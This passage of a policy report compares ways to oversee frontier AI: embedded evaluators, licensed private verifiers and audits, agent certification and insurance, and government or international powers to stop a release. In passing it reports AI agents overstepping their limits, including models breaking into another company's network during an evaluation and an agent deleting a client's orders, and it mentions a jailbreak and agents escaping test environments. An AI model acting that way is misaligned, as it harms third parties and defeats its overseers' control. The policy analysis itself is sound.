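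The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. Anthropic's public wording may have been literally true, but it gave readers more reassurance than the private estimate justified. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed this out. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but it let METR publish the criticism.

Embedded evaluators can also notice problems earlier. An evaluator who is present during training can report a fault while the developer still has time to change its plans, whereas one who receives the model ten days before release may find the fault only after the company has planned the launch. METR's first assessments didn't test this benefit, because they examined the pace of research and the risks of existing models. The clearest proof would be a case in which an evaluator found a fault during training and the developer then fixed it.

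### What it cannot do

Evaluators admitted by agreement cannot make a developer act. METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but it had no power to require extra safeguards or delay the next model. Anthropic postponed its next large training run at the end of November, though it is unclear whether METR's findings influenced the decision.

An agreement with one developer also can't bind the others. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but lists those evaluations as having had no company involvement. Outsiders can learn a good deal by testing a model that anyone can download, but not how the developer uses its unreleased models. A developer that wants to hide this can decline to invite evaluators.

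An agreement also lasts only as long as the host wants it to. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes METR's access as permanent, but Anthropic can revoke it, just as it dropped most of its earlier safety pledge. Revoking it would now attract bad publicity, which gives the arrangement some protection. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when a company might have the most to hide and could cite security concerns as a reason to send the evaluators away.

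Gyges also considers METR too small for the task. Six people can't follow everything that happens in a company with thousands of employees and far more agents, so they have to choose a few questions and rely on staff to point them to the right records. Hiring more evaluators would help but would increase the risk of leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information either time, but evaluators who hold several developers' secrets will be attractive targets.

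Advocates mostly accept these limits and reply that voluntary access is a first step. The AI Evaluator Forum letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside oversight, and its signatories want conditions like theirs codified and enforced. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and measures to control the pace of progress. A law could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators and forbid developers to remove them because their report was unwelcome.

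The reply is convincing to the extent that legislators learn from the voluntary agreements. METR's assessment has already shown that a right to publish is worth much less when the developer can redact any non-public information, and legislators could use that lesson when drafting a statute. But voluntary access could also delay legislation if politicians decide that the companies have dealt with the problem. The White House accord makes this a real possibility because it gives developers official credit for arranging their own checks.

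The EU has begun to consider how more formal arrangements might work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January on embedded evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office wants advice on how to settle disputes over an evaluation's scope, when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe waiting periods. It also asks whether it or another regulator could grade evaluators, who would then have to satisfy a public authority as well as the company that admitted them.

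## Licensed private verifiers under public standards

Grading evaluators, as the EU is considering, would be a step towards a second design, in which the government decides how safe AI must be and licenses competing private bodies to check whether companies meet that standard. A developer would still deal with a private organisation, as Anthropic does with METR, but it could hire only a licensed one, and the government could revoke that organisation's licence.

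### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. In their design, the government sets the outcomes it wants and requires companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. These regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching those outcomes.

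Self-driving cars would suit this design well. A government could set a maximum rate of serious crashes, let private regulators decide how to test the cars, and count the crashes afterwards. A regulator whose clients' cars exceeded the maximum would lose its licence, even if no official understood its tests. AI catastrophes suit the design less well because they are rare, so a careless regulator and a careful one could both have perfect records for years.

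Fathom, a nonprofit, developed a related proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and sponsored SB 813, a California bill on them. The main reasons for using private bodies are that they can pay experts more than a government can and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. The public would still have influence through elected officials, who would choose the goals.

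Government officials still need enough expertise of their own to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

### One verification under the federal draft

The most detailed American version is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026 by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

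Suppose Company A is such a developer and promises in its published safety framework to monitor every agent it runs internally. A testing firm, V, wants to verify A.

V first needs a licence from the director of CAISI. It submits a plan setting out its tests, how it will check that a developer has corrected a fault, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The director can license V only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

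A then hires V, a licensed verifier. Section 112 of the draft requires A to retain one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. A chooses the verifier and presumably pays it, since the draft names no other payer. A must give V prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A can impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, but V must describe any important limit on its access in its report.

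V has to assess whether A complies with the law and its own framework, and whether the framework and A's safeguards are good enough. V compares A's list of monitored agents with records of computing use and finds that a third of the internal agents run on machines the monitoring does not cover.

V sends CAISI a signed report that describes the gap and recommends a correction. Within 30 days of the audit, A must file its own report stating what it has done or intends to do, along with V's opinion on whether that is enough. A then has 14 days to tell V what it has actually done. If new information between audits shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, V has seven days to tell CAISI.

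V can refer violations of section 112 to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who have opted in. It must do so within seven days if it determines that A's failure to comply with the section poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

An attorney general can then ask a court for an order and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If A kept V out of its records for 60 days, the maximum penalty would be $60 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. By leaving agents unmonitored, A would also breach its own framework, which another section of the draft penalises at the same rate.

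The outcome could be different if A's framework had never promised to monitor every agent. V could report that the framework was inadequate, and A could reply that it disagreed. Section 112 sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, and missing or misleading reports, but lists none for leaving a danger uncorrected. CAISI could write rules requiring correction in some circumstances, so much of the law's strength would depend on rules that do not yet exist. A's lawyers might also cite a clause that forbids governments from using certain information to regulate the companies that gave it to CAISI.

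The public would learn little about A in particular, because the draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests and CAISI would publish only summaries of findings across companies. The scheme would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for about five rounds of audits. During those three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how companies deploy them.

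### What the states have done

| Measure | Is an audit mandatory? | Whom it covers | Who pays the verifier | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal discussion draft | Yes, every six months | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Presumably the developer, which hires it | The verifier is immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes; the developer is not |
| California's SB 813 | No | Any developer or deployer that wants an audit | The audited company may pay, but not according to the result | A court may take the audit into account |
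| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer, which hires it | None beyond compliance with the law |
| Virginia's act | No, it only orders a study | Nobody yet | Not decided | Not decided |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that lists OpenAI among its members, opposed SB 813.

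Under the final text of California's SB 813, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run AI in the state, despite what the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Under AB 1405, the agency must also open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

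SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early version in which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. By July 2026 the bill instead centred on a seven-member commission that would write a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding one. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards.

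California is therefore preparing to approve verifiers without having decided what level of safety they should verify. In Hadfield and Clark's terms, it has the private half of a regulatory market but little of the public half. The agency must hold working groups to help identify standards. These could fill part of the gap, but the law does not require anyone to meet those standards.

Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the July bill. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although AI auditing has few of either. They report on the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, and state officials can read the full reports. An auditor can therefore catch a developer that ignores its own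 framework, but would probably pass one that follows a weak framework.

A developer could partly combine the two laws by using a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit, but neither law requires this.

Virginia has not chosen a design. In *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly asked the commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, and what the scheme would cost. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to consider whether a state agency could license IVOs. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

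TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 813, pointed to another IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It warned that developers could face several incompatible sets of "best practices". The warning applies less to California's final law, which requires no audits, but it would matter if several states made audits compulsory.

### How thorough an audit is

Two companies can both pass an audit after very different amounts of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues try to show this difference by grading audits into four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing but does not plan to conduct audits itself.

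At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They see some non-public information but have to trust much of what the company tells them. This is roughly the best that outside checking offered when the paper appeared in January 2026. At the second level, auditors see more internal evidence and examine the company as a whole, so they rely less on what it tells them. The top two levels move towards continuous checking that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. The fourth is meant to give governments enough confidence to rely on it in an international agreement.

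A first-level auditor of Company A might read A's description of its monitoring and test a few agents. A second-level auditor could interview the engineers and compare A's list of agents with its computing records, as V did. But A also keeps those records, so to rule out deception an auditor would need evidence that A could not alter, such as readings from tamper-proof equipment in its data centres.

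Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two levels unachievable without further research. The access terms in the federal draft resemble the second level, while Illinois auditors can see whatever is reasonably necessary to answer a narrower question. If laws required auditors to state the level in every report, customers could at least tell a brief inspection from a thorough one.

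### Certification and insurance for agents

The federal draft and the Illinois law cover only frontier developers, and the federal draft's audits concern catastrophes. Neither would apply to the Dutch bookkeeping service whose agent deleted a wholesaler's orders. AIUC-1, a private standard, is aimed at this kind of product. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), created it for businesses that sell or use agents.

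AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks that a company has the required controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking data or taking an unauthorized action. A certificate lasts a year, but the technical tests take place at least every quarter. Retesting matters because a deployer can change an agent's model, tools or permissions overnight, and an old result may not apply to the new version.

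AIUC also offers insurance against losses that agents cause, and uses audit and test results to judge the risk. An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks.

Suppose an agent like the bookkeeper's has a 2% chance each year of causing a €400,000 loss. The expected loss is

0.02 × €400,000 = €8,000 a year.

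If certification led the bookkeeper to require approval before every deletion, and this cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to €2,000. The insurer could then reduce the premium by up to about €6,000. If certification cost more than that, the bookkeeper would need another reason to buy it, such as a client that insisted on a certificate.

This arrangement works best for losses that are frequent enough for an insurer to estimate and small enough for it to pay. A fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of agents to fail at once, and an insurer would probably cap or exclude such losses. AIUC also profits when more companies adopt the standard it wrote, so it has a commercial reason to keep certification attainable. AIUC-1 is a private scheme, and no public authority sets the level of safety it must deliver, though a government could recognise it or borrow from it.

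### Competition to be lenient

A developer may prefer the verifier that finds the fewest faults, although competition is meant to reward the one with the best methods. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire another verifier next time. Experiments in other fields suggest that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them.

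The main deterrent is the threat of losing the licence. Suppose V's licence earns it $5 million a year in profit, and V could gain another $2 million by being lenient with one client. If V expects to keep the licence for ten more years, it has $50 million to lose, so leniency stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing the licence is above 4%. If the scheme has only a year left to run, V has $5 million to lose, and the threshold rises to 40%. The three-year limit in the federal draft could therefore weaken the deterrent, especially towards the end.

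The draft usefully requires CAISI to revoke a licence if it finds that models the verifier approved do not meet the required level, and lets it order an extra audit to check earlier findings. But the draft does not require that a different verifier do the extra audit or that developers change verifiers every few years. The government could go further by assigning a verifier to each developer, which would stop developers from shopping around but also remove most of the competition between verifiers. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on one developer.

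Rules on auditors' future employment matter too, because an auditor who hopes to work for the client may be lenient. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters, the final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

### The shortage of verifiers

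Earlier versions of SB 53 and three other California bills required independent audits, but later versions did not. The committee's analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could conduct the audits and to what standard. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had described the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

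The number of people needed is not enormous. If ten developers each had two audits a year, and each audit took ten people three months, the work would add up to

10 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 600 person-months a year,

or 50 full-time auditors. That is far more than the six people METR has at Anthropic, but it is small for such a wealthy industry. The harder problem is finding people who understand frontier models and can show that they are independent of the companies where most such people have worked. Continuous checking would also take more staff than this estimate allows.

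Verifiers need expensive access to AI models as well as staff. METR's investigation of OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of model access, according to an article in the California State Senate's *In The News*. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

The Business Software Alliance objects that SB 813 sets few firm minimum qualifications for IVOs. It does not require a set amount of experience, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The agency could add such requirements, though strict ones might leave very few eligible organisations at first. A small group of verifiers would be easier to supervise, but the state would find it harder to remove a bad one because developers would have few alternatives.

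### Legal protection

Legal protection can persuade developers to volunteer for an audit. The presumption in the early version of SB 813 would have protected them strongly, because anyone suing over an injury would have had to rebut the certificate with evidence held largely by the developer. It would also have given developers a reason to buy a lenient certificate. The final law is more balanced. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

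The Business Software Alliance fears that even this will turn voluntary audits into an expectation, since a company without one may look careless in court. Under the law, failing to comply with a standard cannot create liability by itself, but a claimant could still argue that a careful company would have had an audit. Some pressure of this kind may be desirable for agents that can do serious damage, though it would be unfair to punish small companies for not buying an audit that hardly anyone is qualified to perform. The alliance also points out that the law does not set out how the state will formally identify a standard, which leaves judges to work out which audits count.

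Obernolte and Trahan would protect the verifier instead. If a model that V had audited caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue V except over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. A business that lost $1 billion in property could not recover anything from V, even if V had lied in its report. Some protection is practical, because few organisations would agree to audit a model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a cap on damages, or compulsory insurance, would limit that risk while still giving V a financial reason to be careful. Under the draft, V's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence, which may be worth little as the scheme nears its end.

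### Licensing an unsettled science

Under the federal draft, verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It would pass if the chance of disaster were 1%, for an expected cost of $10 billion, but fail if the chance were 10%, for an expected cost of $100 billion. The threshold is 5%, and no existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% one. Even with internal data, METR could only roughly estimate Anthropic's pace, and the probability of an unprecedented disaster is much harder to estimate.

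The test also allows a more profitable or useful model to be more dangerous. The people who benefit from it may not be those who would suffer in a disaster, and the draft includes no guidance on how verifiers should weigh one group against the other.

The Business Software Alliance concludes that licensing verifiers is premature and could favour particular methods before anyone knows which ones work. It would rely instead on companies' own risk management and impact assessments, and on international standards bodies, one of which has already published more than 20 standards on AI. This approach would leave the alliance's members doing much of the checking themselves and would slow the development of better methods, since auditors learn partly by auditing. The federal draft partly allows for the uncertainty by letting each verifier propose its own methods and requiring CAISI to revoke the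 licence if those methods become obsolete.

A more modest licence could start by covering questions that verifiers can already answer, such as whether monitoring covers every internal agent, whether the company has protected its model weights, and whether it has followed its own framework. Verifiers could still publish an opinion on the chance of catastrophe, with their reasons and uncertainty, but the government would not treat that opinion as a certificate of safety.

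## A public authority that can stop a release

A private verifier can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer may release it anyway. The third design gives a government or an international body the power to examine a model without the developer's consent, and to block its release or order its withdrawal.

### Binding developers that refuse

The argument for this power is that some developers would never invite an evaluator such as METR inside. Licensed verifiers have more leverage, but under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft a verifier could do little about a danger the developer had never promised to correct. A government can order a company to do something it has not agreed to, and courts will enforce the order.

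Unlike damages, a stop order can also come before any harm. If a regulator can cancel an unsafe release, a developer gains much less by cutting corners to be first. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, made the point in financial terms, asking whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

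Amodei made a similar demand from inside the industry in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory tests and a government power to block models. Until then, Anthropic had backed laws that mainly required disclosure. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model convinced Amodei that binding rules were needed, and he now wants an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aircraft regulator.

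Under this plan, any model above a set amount of computing power would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or a private body authorised by the government would run the tests. The government would decide whether to block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers, and with safeguards against political favouritism.

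Aircraft are an imperfect precedent, because engineers can estimate how likely a wing is to fail far better than anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. But some failures, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment and attacking another company, are clear enough to act on without an estimate.

### The bills in Congress

Several American bills would give a public authority some version of this power. None had passed by the start of October, when senators left to campaign for the midterm elections.

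Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by the computing power used to train it. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold misses, though a developer might not know until late in training whether the law applied.

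Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). But the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests. A developer that delivered the weights on time could therefore release the model after 21 days, whatever the testers had found.

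Warner's second attempt, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The board would have time to examine a model before release, but its power to block a release would depend on what the standards required and how it could enforce them.

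On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz objected, saying that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that "independent judges" should have a role. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws. His objection shows little about how the whole Senate would vote. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, supports mandatory testing before deployment, and Cruz was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

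A bipartisan law had looked closer two weeks earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

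Two "kill switch" bills focus on models already running. In September the Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Republican, to speed up a bill that would make developers of advanced AI install an emergency switch (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). A House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would also give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a company to slow or shut down a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, which adds that the power would apply when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. An order at that point might limit a disaster but would come too late to prevent it.

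### How a stop order would work

The most detailed procedure is in Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the July successor to their June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office describes emergency orders that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

If a licensed verifier concludes that Company A's newest model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, which lapses after 45 days. Unless the danger leaves no time, the Secretary must first give A notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. A can demand an expedited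 hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. If A ignores the order, it faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation lasting the full 45 days. A wilful breach is a crime.

The reference to internal use matters for agents. OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during an internal evaluation, so a power that applied only to releases would not have stopped them.

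But the bill sets a high threshold for action. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53 and includes the same threshold of $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Destroying €1 billion would take 2,500 accidents like the Dutch wholesaler's, and separate accidents would not count as one incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the government would learn about much more than it could act on, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm. A high threshold is defensible for an emergency power, since shutting down a model used by millions over a €400,000 loss would be excessive, but it leaves smaller repeated failures to other regulators.

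Anthropic's own draft bill would make a stop order harder to obtain. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It also looks weaker than Amodei's June plan, which would let the government act on "unacceptable risks" found by an authorised tester.

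| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June plan | The government | Third-party tests for four dangers | Before release, or later by reversing it | Safeguards against favouritism, not yet specified |
| Warner's September bill | A board in the Commerce Department | Access to the model, judged against the board's standards | Access starts at least 45 days before release | Too little for Cruz, who wanted judges involved |
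| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | At once if there is no time for notice | Expiry dates, a hearing, then the courts |
| Anthropic's October draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | When the court rules | A judge decides before the block takes effect |

Putting a judge first protects developers from arbitrary orders, but an agent that is attacking computers can do great damage while lawyers prepare a case. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend itself afterwards. Its short time limits make this more acceptable, because a temporary order needs less evidence to be worthwhile than a permanent one. Suppose a 45-day stop would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance of disaster without the stop, the order is worthwhile when

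*p* × ½ × $1 trillion > $1 billion,

which means when *p* is above 0.2%. Permanently banning a model that would bring $50 billion of benefits would need a *p* above 5%, even if the ban removed the whole risk. The comparison depends on the developer using the 45 days to fix something. If the model is just as dangerous when the order lapses, the delay has bought very little.

### The voluntary framework and the June withdrawal

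The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw two models without any of these bills. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It has three main steps:

1. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides whether they are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model".
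2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order covers only one of Amodei's four dangers, and one section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order had created a workable structure but should have made it compulsory. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not have made it compulsory without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

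Ten days after the signing, the government took another legal route, described in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), in which five senators questioned the administration. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export control power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Later descriptions called it a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted its controls on 30 June.

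Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing, because a company that has seen a rival lose its models will not treat the next request as optional. The centre leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours rapid technological progress, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. Two cases within a month show that the government can hold up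 a release and that at least one developer waited for its approval, but they do not prove that every later model needed permission.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because the framework remains secret. The White House says it completed the framework on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed a month later to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. The coalition that wrote to Trump on 9 September ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against regulation. The signatories, including ARI (2026), one of the organisers, accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but asked for the standards, structure and procedures. *Democrats press White House on still-secret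 AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports continued pressure in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The second question matters to bodies such as UK AISI, which depend on developers for early access. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

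The five senators had asked how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fault the developer could fix or a capability that nobody should release. Legislators writing a licensing law would have to answer the same questions. Officials can make good decisions in secret, but developers cannot prepare for standards they have not seen, and legislators cannot tell whether the process should become law.

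### The EU AI Office

The EU already has rules that let a public authority stop a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can require documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. Fines for a single violation of a FRONTIER Act order could reach that amount in 30 days. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

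A provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but it does not need approval before release, as it would under a licensing system. The office therefore has to notice a problem and gather evidence while people may already be using the model. This burdens providers of safe models less than universal approval would, but offers weaker protection against a failure on the first day.

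The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office is still deciding how embedded evaluations should work, which suggests that it will rely heavily on outside expertise. Its powers reach further than the American framework in one respect, because the Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, including a Chinese one. It is much harder for the office to reach a model that a company uses only inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

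### International proposals

No existing international body can make a developer stop a release. Some of the proposals would put obligations on companies, some would put them on governments, and others would create no obligations.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The new authority would inspect AI projects above a certain size or capability, require audits, and restrict how far developers could deploy their systems. It would deal directly with laboratories, but could enter one only if the laboratory's country had agreed by treaty. The United States and China would both have to let foreign inspectors near some of their most valuable secrets.

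Robert Trager and colleagues propose a less intrusive arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify governments, not companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This would give China a commercial reason to join, and it would not have to admit foreign inspectors to every laboratory. But inspectors could examine a country's regulations and regulators more easily than they could detect a secret project, and members might hesitate to block imports from a major trading partner.

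Amodei's June essay relies on a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and adopt compatible safety rules, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would try to make staying outside so disadvantageous that other countries eventually accepted its standards. It would not inspect China. The plan could give members more time, but its export controls might convince Chinese leaders that the safety rules were meant to hold China back.

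In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can require a government or company to do anything. The 40-member panel publishes an annual assessment of the evidence, which governments discuss at the dialogue. China takes part in both, and their remit excludes military AI. A shared account of the risks could still make later agreements easier, since governments are unlikely to accept inspections for a danger they do not believe in.

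Britain has proposed an international agreement that would go further than discussion but stop short of a treaty. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over a coalition of democracies. But G20 declarations do not bind their members in law, so the compact would affect developers only if governments turned it into national rules. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so even Britain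 may not make such rules soon.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the Chinese government can already veto AI products and decide what they may say. The difficulty is persuading it to use those powers against the same dangers as other governments, and to let outsiders check that it does.

Open-weight models limit all of these schemes, because nobody can recall the copies once they are published. An authority would have to act before publication or control something else, such as access to the chips that run the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

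### Favouritism, secrecy and expertise

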